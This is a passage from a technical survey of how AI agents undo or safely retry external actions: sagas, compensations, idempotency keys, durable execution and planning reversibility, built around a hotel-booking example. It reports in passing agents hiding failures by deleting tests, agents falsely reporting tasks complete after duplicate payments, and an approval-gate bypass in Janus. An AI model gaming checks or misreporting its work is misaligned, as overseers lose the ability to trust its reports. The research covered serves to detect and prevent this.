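The failed step needs no compensation because it is an ordinary transaction, which the database rolls back. The last step has no compensation either, because the saga is complete once that step commits. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) gives a formal account of the model, in which a compensation undoes the meaning of a step but doesn't necessarily restore the database to its earlier state.

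Compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps often build on earlier ones. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, use the example of an online bookshop that lowers its stock count, packs the books, charges the customer and then tries to book a courier. If no courier is available, the shop has to unpack the books before it can count them as stock again.

### The wrong week as a saga

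Suppose the hotel's terms let the company cancel for a $40 fee.

| Step | Compensation | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the itinerary file | Restore the earlier version | None, if nobody has read the file |
| 2. Take $400 off the client's budget and confirm the booking | Mark the booking as cancelled and add back whatever the hotel refunds | A record of both changes |
| 3. Charge $400 for the hotel | Cancel and ask for a refund | The $40 fee, and two entries on the card statement |
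| 4. Email the client | Send a correction | Two emails, and anything the client did between them |

Working backward, the company sends the correction, gets $360 from the hotel, corrects the database row and restores the file. The client's budget fell from $2,000 to $1,600 and should now be $1,960. Restoring the old value of $2,000 would hide the $40 fee. The compensation for step 2 therefore needs the refund amount, which is available because the hotel refund comes earlier in the reverse order.

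This order also means that the company sends the correction before anyone knows the size of the refund. The company will probably accept that, because a quick correction matters more and it can email the figures later.

The saga guarantee doesn't cover this case, because all four steps succeeded and the saga completed. In the usual life cycle that Colombo and Pace describe, the system stores a compensation when its step succeeds, runs the stored compensations if a later step fails, and discards them when the whole job finishes. That is too early for an agent, because the client may not notice the wrong week for days. Some of the models they survey keep compensations after the job has finished. The travel company needs one of those models, along with a record of the confirmation number and the hotel's cancellation deadline.

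### Going back or going on

Suppose the week is right but the mail server is down, so step 4 fails. If the company followed the definition, it would cancel a correct hotel booking and pay $40 because an email didn't go out. It would do better to wait and send the email again.

Cancelling the room would be backward recovery, which returns to an earlier correct state before continuing. Sending the email again is forward recovery, which fixes the current state and continues from there. In Colombo and Pace's terms, a successful compensation should leave things as they were before the step began, while a successful forward repair should leave them as if the step had worked.

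The company could also correct the wrong week by going forward, which here means asking the hotel to move the booking from 14 June to 21 June. This might cost nothing, and the client would have a room throughout. But it works only if the hotel has a room available that week and someone knows which week is right. Going back requires only a log of what the agent did and a way to counteract each step.

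An agent that recovers by going forward instead of undoing its steps may change more than it needs to. *Mnemosyne*, a design in which a model may propose changes but not commit them, limits how far a repair can spread. In tests on six factory schedules with a broken machine, a local repair changed an average of 7.2 scheduled operations, while recalculating the rest of the schedule changed 59.8. The recalculated schedules generally finished sooner, but a travel company might still prefer the local repair because each changed booking can bring another fee.

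### When a compensation counts as correct

A compensation can run without error and still leave the wrong result. In 1990, Henry Korth, Eliezer Levy and Abraham Silberschatz proposed a test for this, which Colombo and Pace summarise. The test considers a transaction *T*, its compensation *C*, and the set *D* of all other transactions that use data that *T* could have changed. The compensation is sound if *D* has the same outcome whether *T* and *C* both ran or neither did.

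The client's budget shows how strict this is. Suppose the hotel gives a full refund, but another agent uses the budget between the booking and the compensation.

| What the other agent did | Compensation | Result | Result if nobody had booked the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a $250 train ticket | Add $400 | $1,750 left | $1,750 left |
| Bought a $250 train ticket | Write back the old value | $2,000 left | $1,750 left |
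| Turned down an $1,800 cruise because only $1,600 was left | Add $400 | $2,000 left and no cruise | $200 left and a cruise |

Only the first compensation is sound. The second is a mistake that a programmer can fix by adding the money back instead of restoring the old figure. Changing the hotel's compensation can't fix the third, because the damage comes from another agent's decision, and the cruise may be full by the time the $400 comes back.

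Sagas allow this by design. Each step commits by itself, so other jobs can read its results while the saga is still running and may still have to be undone. The company can reduce the risk by marking the $400 as provisional, so that the second agent could wait or ask before turning down the cruise. Keeping the row locked would prevent the problem, but it would bring back the long waits that sagas were meant to avoid.

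With the $40 fee, even the first compensation fails the test, because the budget ends at $1,710 instead of $1,750. Colombo and Pace acknowledge that perfect compensations are rare in practice. They describe later work that relaxes the test by letting the designer decide which differences matter. The travel company might accept a fee below $50 but not a missing room.

### Compensations that strand other work

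A compensating action can also remove something that later work depends on. For example, the company might cancel the hotel but not the airport transfer that a second agent arranged to match it.

*Mnemosyne* deals with this by recording which steps depend on which. Before its runtime accepts a compensation, it checks whether any step still in effect depends on the step being undone. It would not let the agent cancel the hotel before dealing with the transfer.

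One test compared Mnemosyne with Temporal, a workflow engine that companies use to run long jobs reliably, on four cases: a valid repair, a plan based on outdated information, a repair that destroyed evidence of an unsolved problem, and a compensation that stranded a dependent step. Temporal with ordinary safeguards committed all four. With Mnemosyne's checks added, it committed only the valid repair. In a separate test with seven dependency scenarios, simpler systems ended with seven errors in their record of the current state, and Mnemosyne had none.

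The rule about evidence is also useful when a model writes the repairs. An agent can hide a problem by deleting the failing test or cancelling the record of it. In one test, Mnemosyne rejected all 20 such repairs and accepted the eight valid ones. An ordinary workflow without the rule committed the 20 bad repairs.

These tests show that the checks work on the problems they were written for, which the designers chose. The designers present most of the results as evidence that the checks are in place, not as a comparison with other systems. In a less artificial trial, four live language models proposed 40 responses to disruptions in plans already under way. The runtime rejected 16 of them, and none of the 24 it accepted stranded another step. The checks reduced throughput by 5.2 to 6.6 percent compared with the same database path without them.

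The protection covers only recorded dependencies. If the client has booked a flight independently, Mnemosyne has no record of it and will let the company cancel the hotel.

### The point of no return

Compensation works badly for an email, so the agent should send it when nothing else can fail. Researchers on multidatabase systems worked out a general rule for this in the early 1990s. In such a system, one job changes several databases that belong to different organisations, and no one can force them all to commit together. The rule puts the steps in this order:

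| Position | Type of step | If the step fails | In the trip booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Compensatable: the company can counteract it afterwards | Compensate for the steps before it | Writing the file, updating the row, placing a free hold on a room |
| Next, and only once | Pivot: it can fail, and nobody can counteract it once it succeeds | Compensate for the steps before it | Paying $400 at a non-refundable rate |
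| Last | Retriable: it succeeds if repeated often enough | Repeat it | Sending the email |

When a job's steps run in this order, the company never has to leave the job half done. It can undo the completed steps until the pivot succeeds, and after that it can finish the job because every remaining step will eventually work if retried.

A job with two pivots can get stuck between them. Suppose the client needs a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel room. If the agent buys the flight and then finds that the hotel is full, it can't undo the first purchase or complete the second. The solution is to replace one of the pivots with a compensatable step and a retriable one. If the hotel will hold a room without charge, the agent can place the hold, buy the flight, and then confirm the room. The hold is compensatable because the agent can let it lapse, and the confirmation is retriable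 as long as the hotel has promised to honour the hold.

Software companies give developers a simpler version of this advice. AxonOps, for example, recommends in its documentation that steps that can't be compensated, such as sending email, should go last. This is enough when there is one such step, but it doesn't help when there are two that can each fail.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent, because nobody has a list of its steps to sort. The runtime can apply part of it by holding back a non-refundable payment until the agent has reserved everything else for the trip, but only if the runtime has a list of what else must be reserved.

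A step labelled "retriable" can also fail every time. If the client's address has a typo, resending the email won't deliver it. And the rule protects only against steps that fail. If every step succeeds and someone then notices the wrong week, the company has already passed the pivot and can't go back, so the best time to check the dates is just before the pivot.

### When the compensations fail

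A compensation is an action like any other, and it can fail too. Suppose a job has ten steps to compensate for, and each compensation works 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90 percent. A company that undoes 200 such jobs a month would have about 19 that it couldn't undo completely. If each compensation worked 95 percent of the time, only 60 percent of the jobs would come out clean.

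Retrying each failed compensation once would raise the 90 percent to 99.9 percent if the two attempts were independent, but often they aren't. For example, a hotel that refuses a refund because the deadline has passed will refuse again a minute later. Repeating a refund request can also refund the money twice, especially after a crash, when the runtime may have no record of which compensations it has already run.

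Skipping a failed compensation and carrying on with the rest can make matters worse. If the hotel refuses to cancel, the company still has a room for the wrong week, and its database should still show that booking. Colombo and Pace make the same point about the bookshop, which shouldn't raise its stock count if nobody managed to unpack the books. In most of these designs, a failed compensation eventually goes to a person, who needs a list of what has been undone and what hasn't.

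### Where compensations come from

Someone or something has to supply the compensations the company needs, and there are four main ways to do it.

| Source | Who or what supplies the compensation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | A programmer, for each job | Someone has to foresee the steps |
| Read from configuration | The developer of a tool, once for that tool | Some tools have no entry |
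| Proposed by a model | A language model, while planning or after a failure | The model can be wrong |
| Generated from the data | The runtime, from the values an action is about to change | It covers only data, and it can overwrite other people's changes |

Programmers traditionally write compensations by hand. Colombo and Pace describe the Business Process Execution Language, a standard for linking web services, in which a programmer attaches a compensation to each part of a process. The compensation can include whatever the business needs, such as an apology to the customer. This works for a bookshop whose orders always follow the same path, but an agent that chooses among ten tools at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences.

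It still has only ten tools, so a developer can write one compensation per tool and let the runtime work out the order in which to run them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The RAC software sits between an existing agent and its tools and logs every call. Each tool can have a partner that reverses it. For example, the tool for booking a flight is paired with the one for cancelling it. The developer can list these pairs in the agent's settings, or the maker of a tool can add the partner's name to the tool's description, where every agent that uses the tool can find it. RAC asks a language model for the pair only if it finds neither.

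Cancelling a booking requires the right input as well as the right tool. For a flight, the input is the confirmation reference that the airline returned when the agent booked it. RAC takes the reference from the log, using a rule from the developer or, if there isn't one, a guess from the model.

When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the failure looks temporary. If that doesn't work, it prompts the model for another tool that could do the same thing. If that also fails, it runs the compensations for the whole task in reverse order. It then adds a summary to the text the agent reads, so that the agent doesn't, for example, charge a change fee for a flight change that RAC has just reversed.

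### Leaving recovery to the model

In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025), who later designed Mnemosyne, give the language model a much larger role. The model plans the job, decides what to record and writes a compensation for each step. A separate agent checks the results before other agents can use them. The system also keeps a graph of which steps depend on which and under what conditions. After a failure, it uses the graph to find the smallest set of steps it has to undo and undoes them in reverse order, whereas RAC always undoes everything.

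Planning recovery in advance can use many tokens and take a long time. Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, with a plain agent, and with an agent whose prompt explained how to recover from failures. They ran each task three times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast Google model. In one scheduling task whose description listed the possible failures, RAC used about 9,000 tokens and took 15 seconds, while SagaLLM used 238,000 tokens, took almost ten minutes and ran 137 compensations.

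The plain agent also succeeded in every run of the five planning tasks whose failures the prompt described, and it used fewer tokens than RAC on three of them. So RAC's extra mechanisms may not be worth having for failures already described to the agent.

Failures that the prompt didn't mention separated the methods more clearly:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
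|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

On the first task, RAC took 18 seconds and SagaLLM took almost nine minutes. When an unexpected failure makes SagaLLM's plan obsolete, it makes a new one, which can undo work that was fine. In an extra run of the second task without a token limit, SagaLLM made ten plans, used 5 million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

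The third task is the closest to the travel company's problem, since the agent has to cancel two good bookings to leave nothing behind. RAC did best, but it used 189,000 tokens, compared with SagaLLM's 95,000, and recorded 15 compensations when two should have been enough. When Perera and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, all four methods failed in all three runs. They attribute the decline to hallucinations. Three runs are too few to be sure of the cause, but using a stronger model evidently doesn't always improve the cleanup.

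RAC's advantage over SagaLLM is also uncertain because the published SagaLLM code didn't run. Perera and colleagues repaired it by following the description in the original paper, and its slow and repetitive planning may partly come from those repairs. They have released the repaired version. They report that RAC's overall advantage on complex problems is 1.5 to 8 times in both time and tokens.

When RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is the riskiest part of its design. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many harmless tools have no opposite (there is no "unprint" command, for instance), and an error for each one would interrupt ordinary work. But an email tool may have no opposite either. RAC would then treat the email to the client as harmless, skip it during the rollback and report that it had undone the job. Perera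 and colleagues suggest letting the user decide in such cases, or asking a model whether the tool has side effects, but leave both for later work.

### Compensations made from the data

When an action changes rows in a database, the runtime can work out the compensation from the data, without asking a programmer or a model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, built a runtime that does this. A program stands between the agent and the database, intercepts each SQL command (SQL is the usual language for querying and changing databases) and adds a statement before it and another after it. If the agent lowers the client's budget, the three statements do the following:

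1. The first saves the rows that the command is about to change, including the budget of $2,000.
2. The second is the agent's own command, which sets the budget to $1,600.
3. The third records the keys, or identifiers, of the affected rows.

All three run in a single transaction, so the database can't keep the change without also keeping the information needed to reverse it. To undo the command, Planarian writes the saved values back. If the agent added a row, Planarian finds it by its recorded key and deletes it. If the agent deleted a row, Planarian restores it from the saved copy.

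If Planarian can't make a command reversible, it rejects the command before it runs. RAC makes the opposite assumption. Planarian may block a harmless call, but it won't let an unfamiliar one through and later report a complete rollback.

Planarian also restores the agent's files and running programs, so that they match the database. Each restore point combines a snapshot of the agent's machine with a position in the list of calls to outside services. To roll back, Planarian stops the agent's programs, reverses the calls made after the restore point from last to first, and then restores the files and programs.

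After a rollback, it keeps the conversation and adds a note that the rollback happened. The note describes the restored state and what went wrong after that point on earlier attempts. Unlike rewinding both files and conversation in Claude Code, this keeps the evidence of the mistake and lets the model see which of its edits are gone.

Guo and colleagues tested the whole system on 50 database tasks, with a restore point after every request and a rollback of both the machine and the database, and found that it added 3 percent to the total time. Each database request took 1.3 times as long, but that accounted for less than 0.3 percent of the total because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The test replayed recorded requests, so it measured speed but not whether an agent would roll back at the right moment.

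In a test with video games, an agent that lost could choose to return to an earlier point and read what had happened on previous attempts. In a Mario game, it scored 15 times as much as an agent that couldn't go back, and in versions of Flappy Bird and Minecraft it scored 1.4 times as much. Part of the gain didn't come from rollback, since taking snapshots without using them also raised the score, perhaps by changing the game's timing. Nothing in a game crosses the system boundary, so these results apply to the easiest kind of rollback.

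Planarian's biggest limitation is that it assumes nobody else changes the data the agent reads or writes. Guo and colleagues need this assumption because they can freeze the agent's machine during a snapshot, but not an outside database. The assumption would often be false in the travel company's database, and Planarian would then make the mistake from the budget example, writing back $2,000 and erasing the charge for the train ticket. The method is therefore safest where the agent has its own data, such as a test database or one customer's separate records.

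Planarian's prototype also covers only SQL databases. It could undo the database row and the itinerary file, but it would reject the charge and the email. A developer could add support for the charge by writing a compensation that asks the hotel for a refund, at the cost of the $40 fee. This approach would not work for the email, because the only available compensation is another email.

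## Crashes, retries and duplicated effects

To compensate for a charge, the company has to know that the charge happened. Suppose the agent has the right week this time. It sends the hotel a request to charge $400, and no reply comes. After 30 seconds the runtime stops waiting and reports a timeout. The agent gets the same timeout whatever became of the request:

| What happened to the request | If the agent sends it again | If the agent doesn't |
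|---|---|---|
| It never reached the hotel | One charge | No charge and no room |
| The hotel charged the card, but the reply got lost | Two charges | One charge |
| It is waiting in a queue and will go through later | Two charges | One charge |

### Checking before trying again

The agent could look up the hotel's list of charges and send the request again only if the charge isn't there. This works in the first two cases. In the third, the charge isn't on the list yet, so the agent pays again and the first charge arrives afterwards.

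Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking can't solve the third case unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose the agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when a request has vanished, which requires sending the request again. If the first request is instead delayed by eleven minutes, every check in the first ten minutes gives the same result as if it had vanished, so the agent sends it again and the hotel charges twice. In general, if the agent finishes within time *T* and the hotel's list lags behind its charges by λ, any delay longer than *T* + λ produces a duplicate.

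Li also ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with simulated services for billing, email and similar work. When the reply to a completed request got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56 percent of episodes. That rate ranged from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for Grok 4.7. The instructions included a sentence requiring every action to happen exactly once, and duplication rates were higher without it.

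Being able to check whether an action had already happened could lead to more duplicates. The strong models duplicated about 30 percent of the actions they could check but not safely repeat, and 13 percent of those they couldn't check at all. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a person.

A runtime can enforce a waiting period before the check, which works well if the delay is short and predictable. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99 percent of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84 percent, and the average task took 50 minutes.

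Software that retries automatically is even riskier, because it can repeat a payment before the model gets any error message. Adding such retries cut the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 72 to 50 percent. The company also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent stated in its final report that the task was complete.

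### Idempotency keys

The payment company Stripe explains in its documentation, *Idempotent requests*, how a receiver can use an idempotency key to recognise a repeated request. The client creates a unique key, preferably a long random string, and sends it with the request. Stripe carries out the request and saves its reply under that key. If the client retries a card charge with the same key, Stripe returns the saved reply without charging the card again.

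The travel agent can then retry safely in all three cases in the table if the hotel's payment service supports keys. If the first request never arrived, the retry makes the charge. If the first request is still in a queue, whichever request the service processes first makes the charge, and the other has no further effect.

Idempotency keys, which let a receiver recognize a retry, have limits. In the older version of its API, Stripe can delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and it then treats a request with that key as new. Stripe returns an error if a request reuses a key with a different amount. The first request must also include the key, because the receiver can't use a key added only to the retry to match the two requests.

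When Li made keys available for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat, agents used them in 98 percent of episodes. Duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61 to 9 percent. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of delayed requests, and none of these produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry.

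### Durable execution

While idempotency keys protect one request at a time, durable execution protects a whole job by logging the result of each step. *LogAct* (2026) cites Temporal and Restate as systems that record results that might differ on a second run, then replay them after a crash.

Suppose the travel company's server crashes after the hotel has confirmed the booking but before the email goes out. The engine restarts the program from the beginning. When the program reaches the payment step, the engine finds the hotel's reply in the log and returns it without contacting the hotel. The program continues with the same confirmation number and sends the email. This can work for an agent too, if the engine also logs the model's replies and returns them during the replay.

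A crash can still happen after the charge but before the engine records it, and the engine may then run the payment step again. *Nexus* (2026) notes that Dapr Workflow, another system of this kind, can run external actions more than once, so Dapr's documentation recommends making them safe to repeat. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime that logs every effect before it happens, but after a crash the service may still have to settle the outcome of a call. Durable execution therefore needs idempotency keys for any step that may have been in progress when the crash happened.

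Developers of agent frameworks often promise that a job can resume without making clear which work will be repeated. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. LangGraph, a widely used framework, did not repeat completed work when a job paused for a person's answer, but it repeated recorded work after Khan killed the process. CrewAI reran completed work when a checkpoint was restored, although according to its documentation it wouldn't. Developers using LlamaIndex Workflows were told to expect some repetition and make their steps safe to repeat.

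A single approval could also lead to several payments. When several processes resumed from the same approval at once, nearly all carried out the approved action. Khan fixed this with a gate in the shared database that lets only one process use an approval.

### When the retry is a different request

Idempotency keys and durable execution both depend on a retry sending the same request. An ordinary program does this because it runs the same code on the same saved data. An agent that restarts from a full log can too. But when someone rewinds the agent to a checkpoint from before a payment, the conversation no longer contains the payment request, and the model has to write it again.

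The new request may differ slightly from the old one:

| | First request | Request after the restore |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 7F3A | C21E |
| Amount | $400 | $400 |
| Arrival | 21 June | 21 June |
| Note to the hotel | Client prefers a quiet room | Quiet room if possible |

A person would take these for the same booking. The payment service compares the keys, finds no match and charges the card again.

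Making the model less random doesn't reliably prevent this. Zheng and colleagues note that hardware rounding differences can change a model's output even when its randomness setting is zero. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee an identical run either. It also says a replay system needs a rule for calls that don't match anything in its record, since the agent may make different calls the second time.

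Calculating the key from the request solves only part of the problem. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

where a hash is a short code that a program derives from longer data. An exact repeat within the same time period gets the same key. But if the model rewords the note to the hotel, the key changes. It also changes if the retry falls in the next period. The opposite mistake is possible too, because a client who really wants two identical rooms could get only one.

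### The ACRFence test

In March 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when an agent pays and then returns to an earlier checkpoint. They used Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that detected duplicates by their reference numbers. In their main example, the agent creates a reference number and transfers $500, and then a bad reply from another service crashes it. After the restore, the agent creates a new reference number and transfers another $500, which the bank records as a second valid payment.

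All 10 runs with a restore duplicated the payment, and none of the 10 without one did. The test was small, with one model and simulated services, and Zheng and colleagues placed the checkpoint just before the action that couldn't be undone. The test shows the failure can happen, but not how often in practice. An agent might have avoided the duplicate payment if its runtime had supplied the reference number.

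Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks. These included CrewAI resending emails and retries in n8n, a workflow tool, causing repeated charges. Some of the reports have little to do with restored payments, such as one about Cursor's undo feature reverting the work of unrelated agents. They also warn that people could deliberately abuse restore features.

The paper's proposed fix, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and log actions that can't be undone. The paper doesn't include an implementation, so it has no results on how well ACRFence works.

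### A record that survives the rollback

ACRFence and several other 2026 designs contain parts of the same solution. For the $400 charge, the parts fit together like this:

1. The runtime creates a key for the payment and saves it before making the call. The model never handles the key.
2. The runtime logs what it is about to do, including the hotel, the amount and the dates.
3. It sends the request with the key and logs the reply.
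4. After a crash, it looks for logged requests that have no reply. For each one, it asks the receiver what happened or sends the saved request again with the same key.
5. If someone rolls the agent back, the runtime restores the files and the conversation but keeps the log of external effects.
6. When the restored agent makes a call, the runtime compares it with the log. If an equivalent call is there, the runtime returns the stored reply. Otherwise it treats the call as a new action.

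Models can choose the wrong key when they retry a request, and a runtime that attaches the key itself avoids this problem. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request, its valid key and an extra key that wouldn't work. Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covered only four software tasks, and the models ran without extended reasoning.

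In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a runtime and switched off its safeguards, and found that the second and fourth steps do different jobs. The full runtime repeated none of 200 interrupted or redelivered actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. When Xu kept the log and the keys but switched off the check it makes with the receiver after a crash, the runtime still made no duplicates. But in all 100 cases where it had crashed just after an action, it couldn't establish whether the action had happened. With that version, the travel company wouldn't have paid twice, but it wouldn't have known whether to send the client a confirmation.

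The safeguards slowed the runtime in the Windows tests. The full version handled 3 actions a second, compared with about 21 for the simplest version, and its median action took 91 milliseconds longer. That delay would hardly matter to an agent that spends 30 seconds on each step. A more serious drawback was that when the runtime couldn't save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unfinished rather than record them as complete without proof.

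For the fourth step, *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) has the rule "reopen is not redispatch", which is much like Cordon's. After a crash, the runtime may query a service for a receipt if the service supports this, but it must not resend a request whose outcome is unknown.

The sixth step is the least certain because it requires judging which calls are equivalent. ACRFence would use a second language model, which would ignore differences in reference numbers and times but check for differences in the amount or recipient. If a call differed in an important way, ACRFence would block it until the agent's run had a new branch identifier, which marks the change as deliberate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or that someone could deceive it.

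Even a correct comparison can leave an earlier effect to undo. Suppose the company rolls the agent back because it booked 14 June, and the agent then books 21 June. The comparison correctly treats the second booking as a new action, but the first is still in force, and someone has to cancel it. The restored agent has no memory of the first booking unless the runtime supplies a record of it, as Planarian does.

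### Janus and Praxa

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a runtime that records the reasons for allowing an action before the action takes place. When an agent proposes a payment, Janus checks it against the company's rules and saves the proposal, the decision and any approval in a signed log. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so an auditor can detect later changes to any entry. An auditor with a copy of the log and one public key can recheck every decision without running the model again.

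Arslan tested what happened when Janus crashed between steps. In 144 crashes in one setup and 81 in another, Janus resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. In a separate 72-hour test, Arslan killed the program that writes the log 81,033 times and found no damage to the log's integrity.

A third test used 50 invented loan applications and a lending limit of €5,000. The model approved no loans above the limit when its prompt included the limit, but approved six when only the company's rules included it. An ordinary agent paid all six, but Janus paid none. Arslan points out that an ordinary agent with the same simple check on the amount would also have refused them, so this test mainly shows that Janus applies the check and records why.

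None of this guarantees that a hotel charges the card only once. Janus sends each effect at least once, and the component that connects it to ordinary tools doesn't pass on the idempotency key. If a crash interrupts a payment request, the hotel may receive the request twice, with no key to identify the second as a duplicate.

While preparing the tests, Arslan also found that Janus could apply an approval to the wrong request. If Janus restarted while waiting for a person to approve a payment of 100, the agent could propose 1,000,000 instead, and Janus would apply the approval to the larger amount. Every log entry looked valid. Arslan changed Janus to tie each approval to the exact proposal, then had to block five ways of bypassing this first fix.

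Praxa focuses on what happens after the runtime sends a request. Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, distinguishes an action the agent has proposed from one the rules allow, one the runtime has sent and one whose effect it has confirmed. A reply reporting success doesn't by itself confirm the effect. If the hotel's reply times out, Praxa marks the payment as uncertain until it can check the hotel's records, and the agent can't change that status by saying the payment worked.

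The evidence for Praxa is weaker. Creadore reports that it passed 1,027 tests of individual software parts and 89 tests in a setting closer to its live one. In a comparison of two ways of coordinating its agents, both recovered from all 18 simulated crashes just after a change became permanent. In another experiment, an agent completed 17 of 36 attempts at computer tasks both with and without extra planning, checking and rollback, but used 37 percent more input tokens with them. Creadore has planned but not run a test with false confirmations and uncertain outcomes, which is closer to the problem of the missing hotel reply.

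### When the receiver offers no help

Many services have neither idempotency keys nor a reliable way to look up a request. Some accept conditional requests instead, such as "mark this booking as paid only if it is still pending". In one set of Xu's tests, even the simpler runtimes never repeated such a change, because the first request changed the status and the service therefore rejected the second.

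Without any of these features, the company has to risk either repeating an action or leaving it undone. It should probably resend the client's email, since a second copy is a minor nuisance and a missing one could leave the client without the hotel's address. For a $400 payment, the runtime should stop and ask a person.

How the runtime describes a problem can affect whether the model asks for help. Li tested a runtime that told the model the runtime would check before repeating an action. When requests were delayed, GPT-6 Sol then asked a person in 3 percent of episodes instead of 12. Its duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent, because the runtime couldn't detect a delayed request either. Telling the model only that the outcome was unknown would have been safer. Someone at the travel company could then phone the hotel before the agent tried to pay again.

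## Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

A runtime might resend an email after a timeout but ask a person before repeating a $400 charge. To distinguish the two calls, it usually relies on a label that a developer attached to each tool in advance. Researchers proposed several labelling schemes during 2026. The schemes differ most in how they classify the charge and the email, the two actions that the travel company can't undo by itself.

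### Reversibility in automated planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from one state to another. Researchers in this field call an action reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state from before it. If *a*(*s*) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, then *a* is reversible in *s* when there is a sequence π such that

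π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*

Whether an action can be undone depends on what the planner's model includes in the state. If the model records only bookings, cancelling a hotel booking reverses it. If the model also records money, a $40 cancellation fee makes the booking irreversible, because no later action by the agent can recover the $40.

It also matters whether the same undo plan works for every state the system could have been in before the action. Suppose a tool sets the client's budget to $1,600. The undo plan is to set it back to $2,000 if it was $2,000 before, or to $1,800 if it was $1,800. Each state has an undo plan, but no single plan works for both, and the new figure doesn't show which one to use, so the runtime needs a record of the old value.

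Morak, Chrpa and colleagues give the condition under which one undo plan is always enough in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (July 2026). The action and every step of its undo plan may touch only facts that the action's precondition fixes. A tool that runs only when the budget is $2,000 and lowers it to $1,600 can meet this condition, but a tool that overwrites the budget whatever its current value can't.

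Many actions, and the attempts to undo them, have uncertain outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if an attempt to undo it might succeed, and strongly reversible if some policy guarantees that it will eventually be undone. A hotel booking is weakly reversible at best if the refund depends on the hotel's goodwill. The guarantee assumes that repeated attempts eventually produce every possible outcome, which isn't true if the hotel has decided to refuse.

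Finding out whether an undo plan exists can be very hard. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) settled the simplest case, and *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) added cases with uncertain outcomes. The 2026 paper covers whole types of action, such as loading any package onto any truck.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
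| Can later actions undo this action, if all outcomes are certain? | PSPACE-complete |
| Might they undo it, if outcomes are uncertain? | PSPACE-complete |
| Are they guaranteed to undo it? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Does one policy guarantee this for every starting state? | At least as hard as EXPTIME, at most NEXPTIME |
| Is every action of this type reversible, for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
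| Is every action of this type reversible under an arbitrary condition, for any set of objects? | Undecidable |

No known method solves every PSPACE-complete problem quickly. EXPTIME-complete problems need time that grows exponentially with their size in the worst case, and no program can correctly answer every instance of an undecidable problem. The budget example helps explain the fourth row. If two starting states lead to the same later state, a policy given only the current state can't determine which starting state to restore.

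These are worst cases, and a tool with an obvious opposite is easy to classify. The bigger obstacle for agents is that a planner needs a model of every available action and its effects, including what the hotel will do. Nobody has such a model for an agent that works with outside companies.

### The cost of going back

Even a guaranteed undo can be too expensive to use. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) therefore examines whether an agent can undo an action within a given budget.

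In one example, a shopping agent orders an item that is in its cart. Undoing the order means getting the item back into the cart. Returning a shipped item costs 10 units, and every other action costs 1. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item and add it again, which costs 3. If it has shipped, the agent has to return the item, search for it and add it again, which costs 12.

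Those figures assume that the item is still available, but it may sell out before the agent can add it. Each failed attempt adds another 2 units, and the agent could fail any number of times, so the total for recovery has no upper limit. By contrast, undoing the addition of an item to the cart never takes more than 1 unit.

Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before any action whose worst-case recovery cost is too high. That rule can be stricter than necessary. If adding the item worked half the time, recovery after shipping would cost 10 + 2/0.5 = 14 units on average, only slightly more than 12. They leave out averages because their model contains no probabilities, but a travel company could estimate those probabilities from its own refund records.

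### Labels that developers assign

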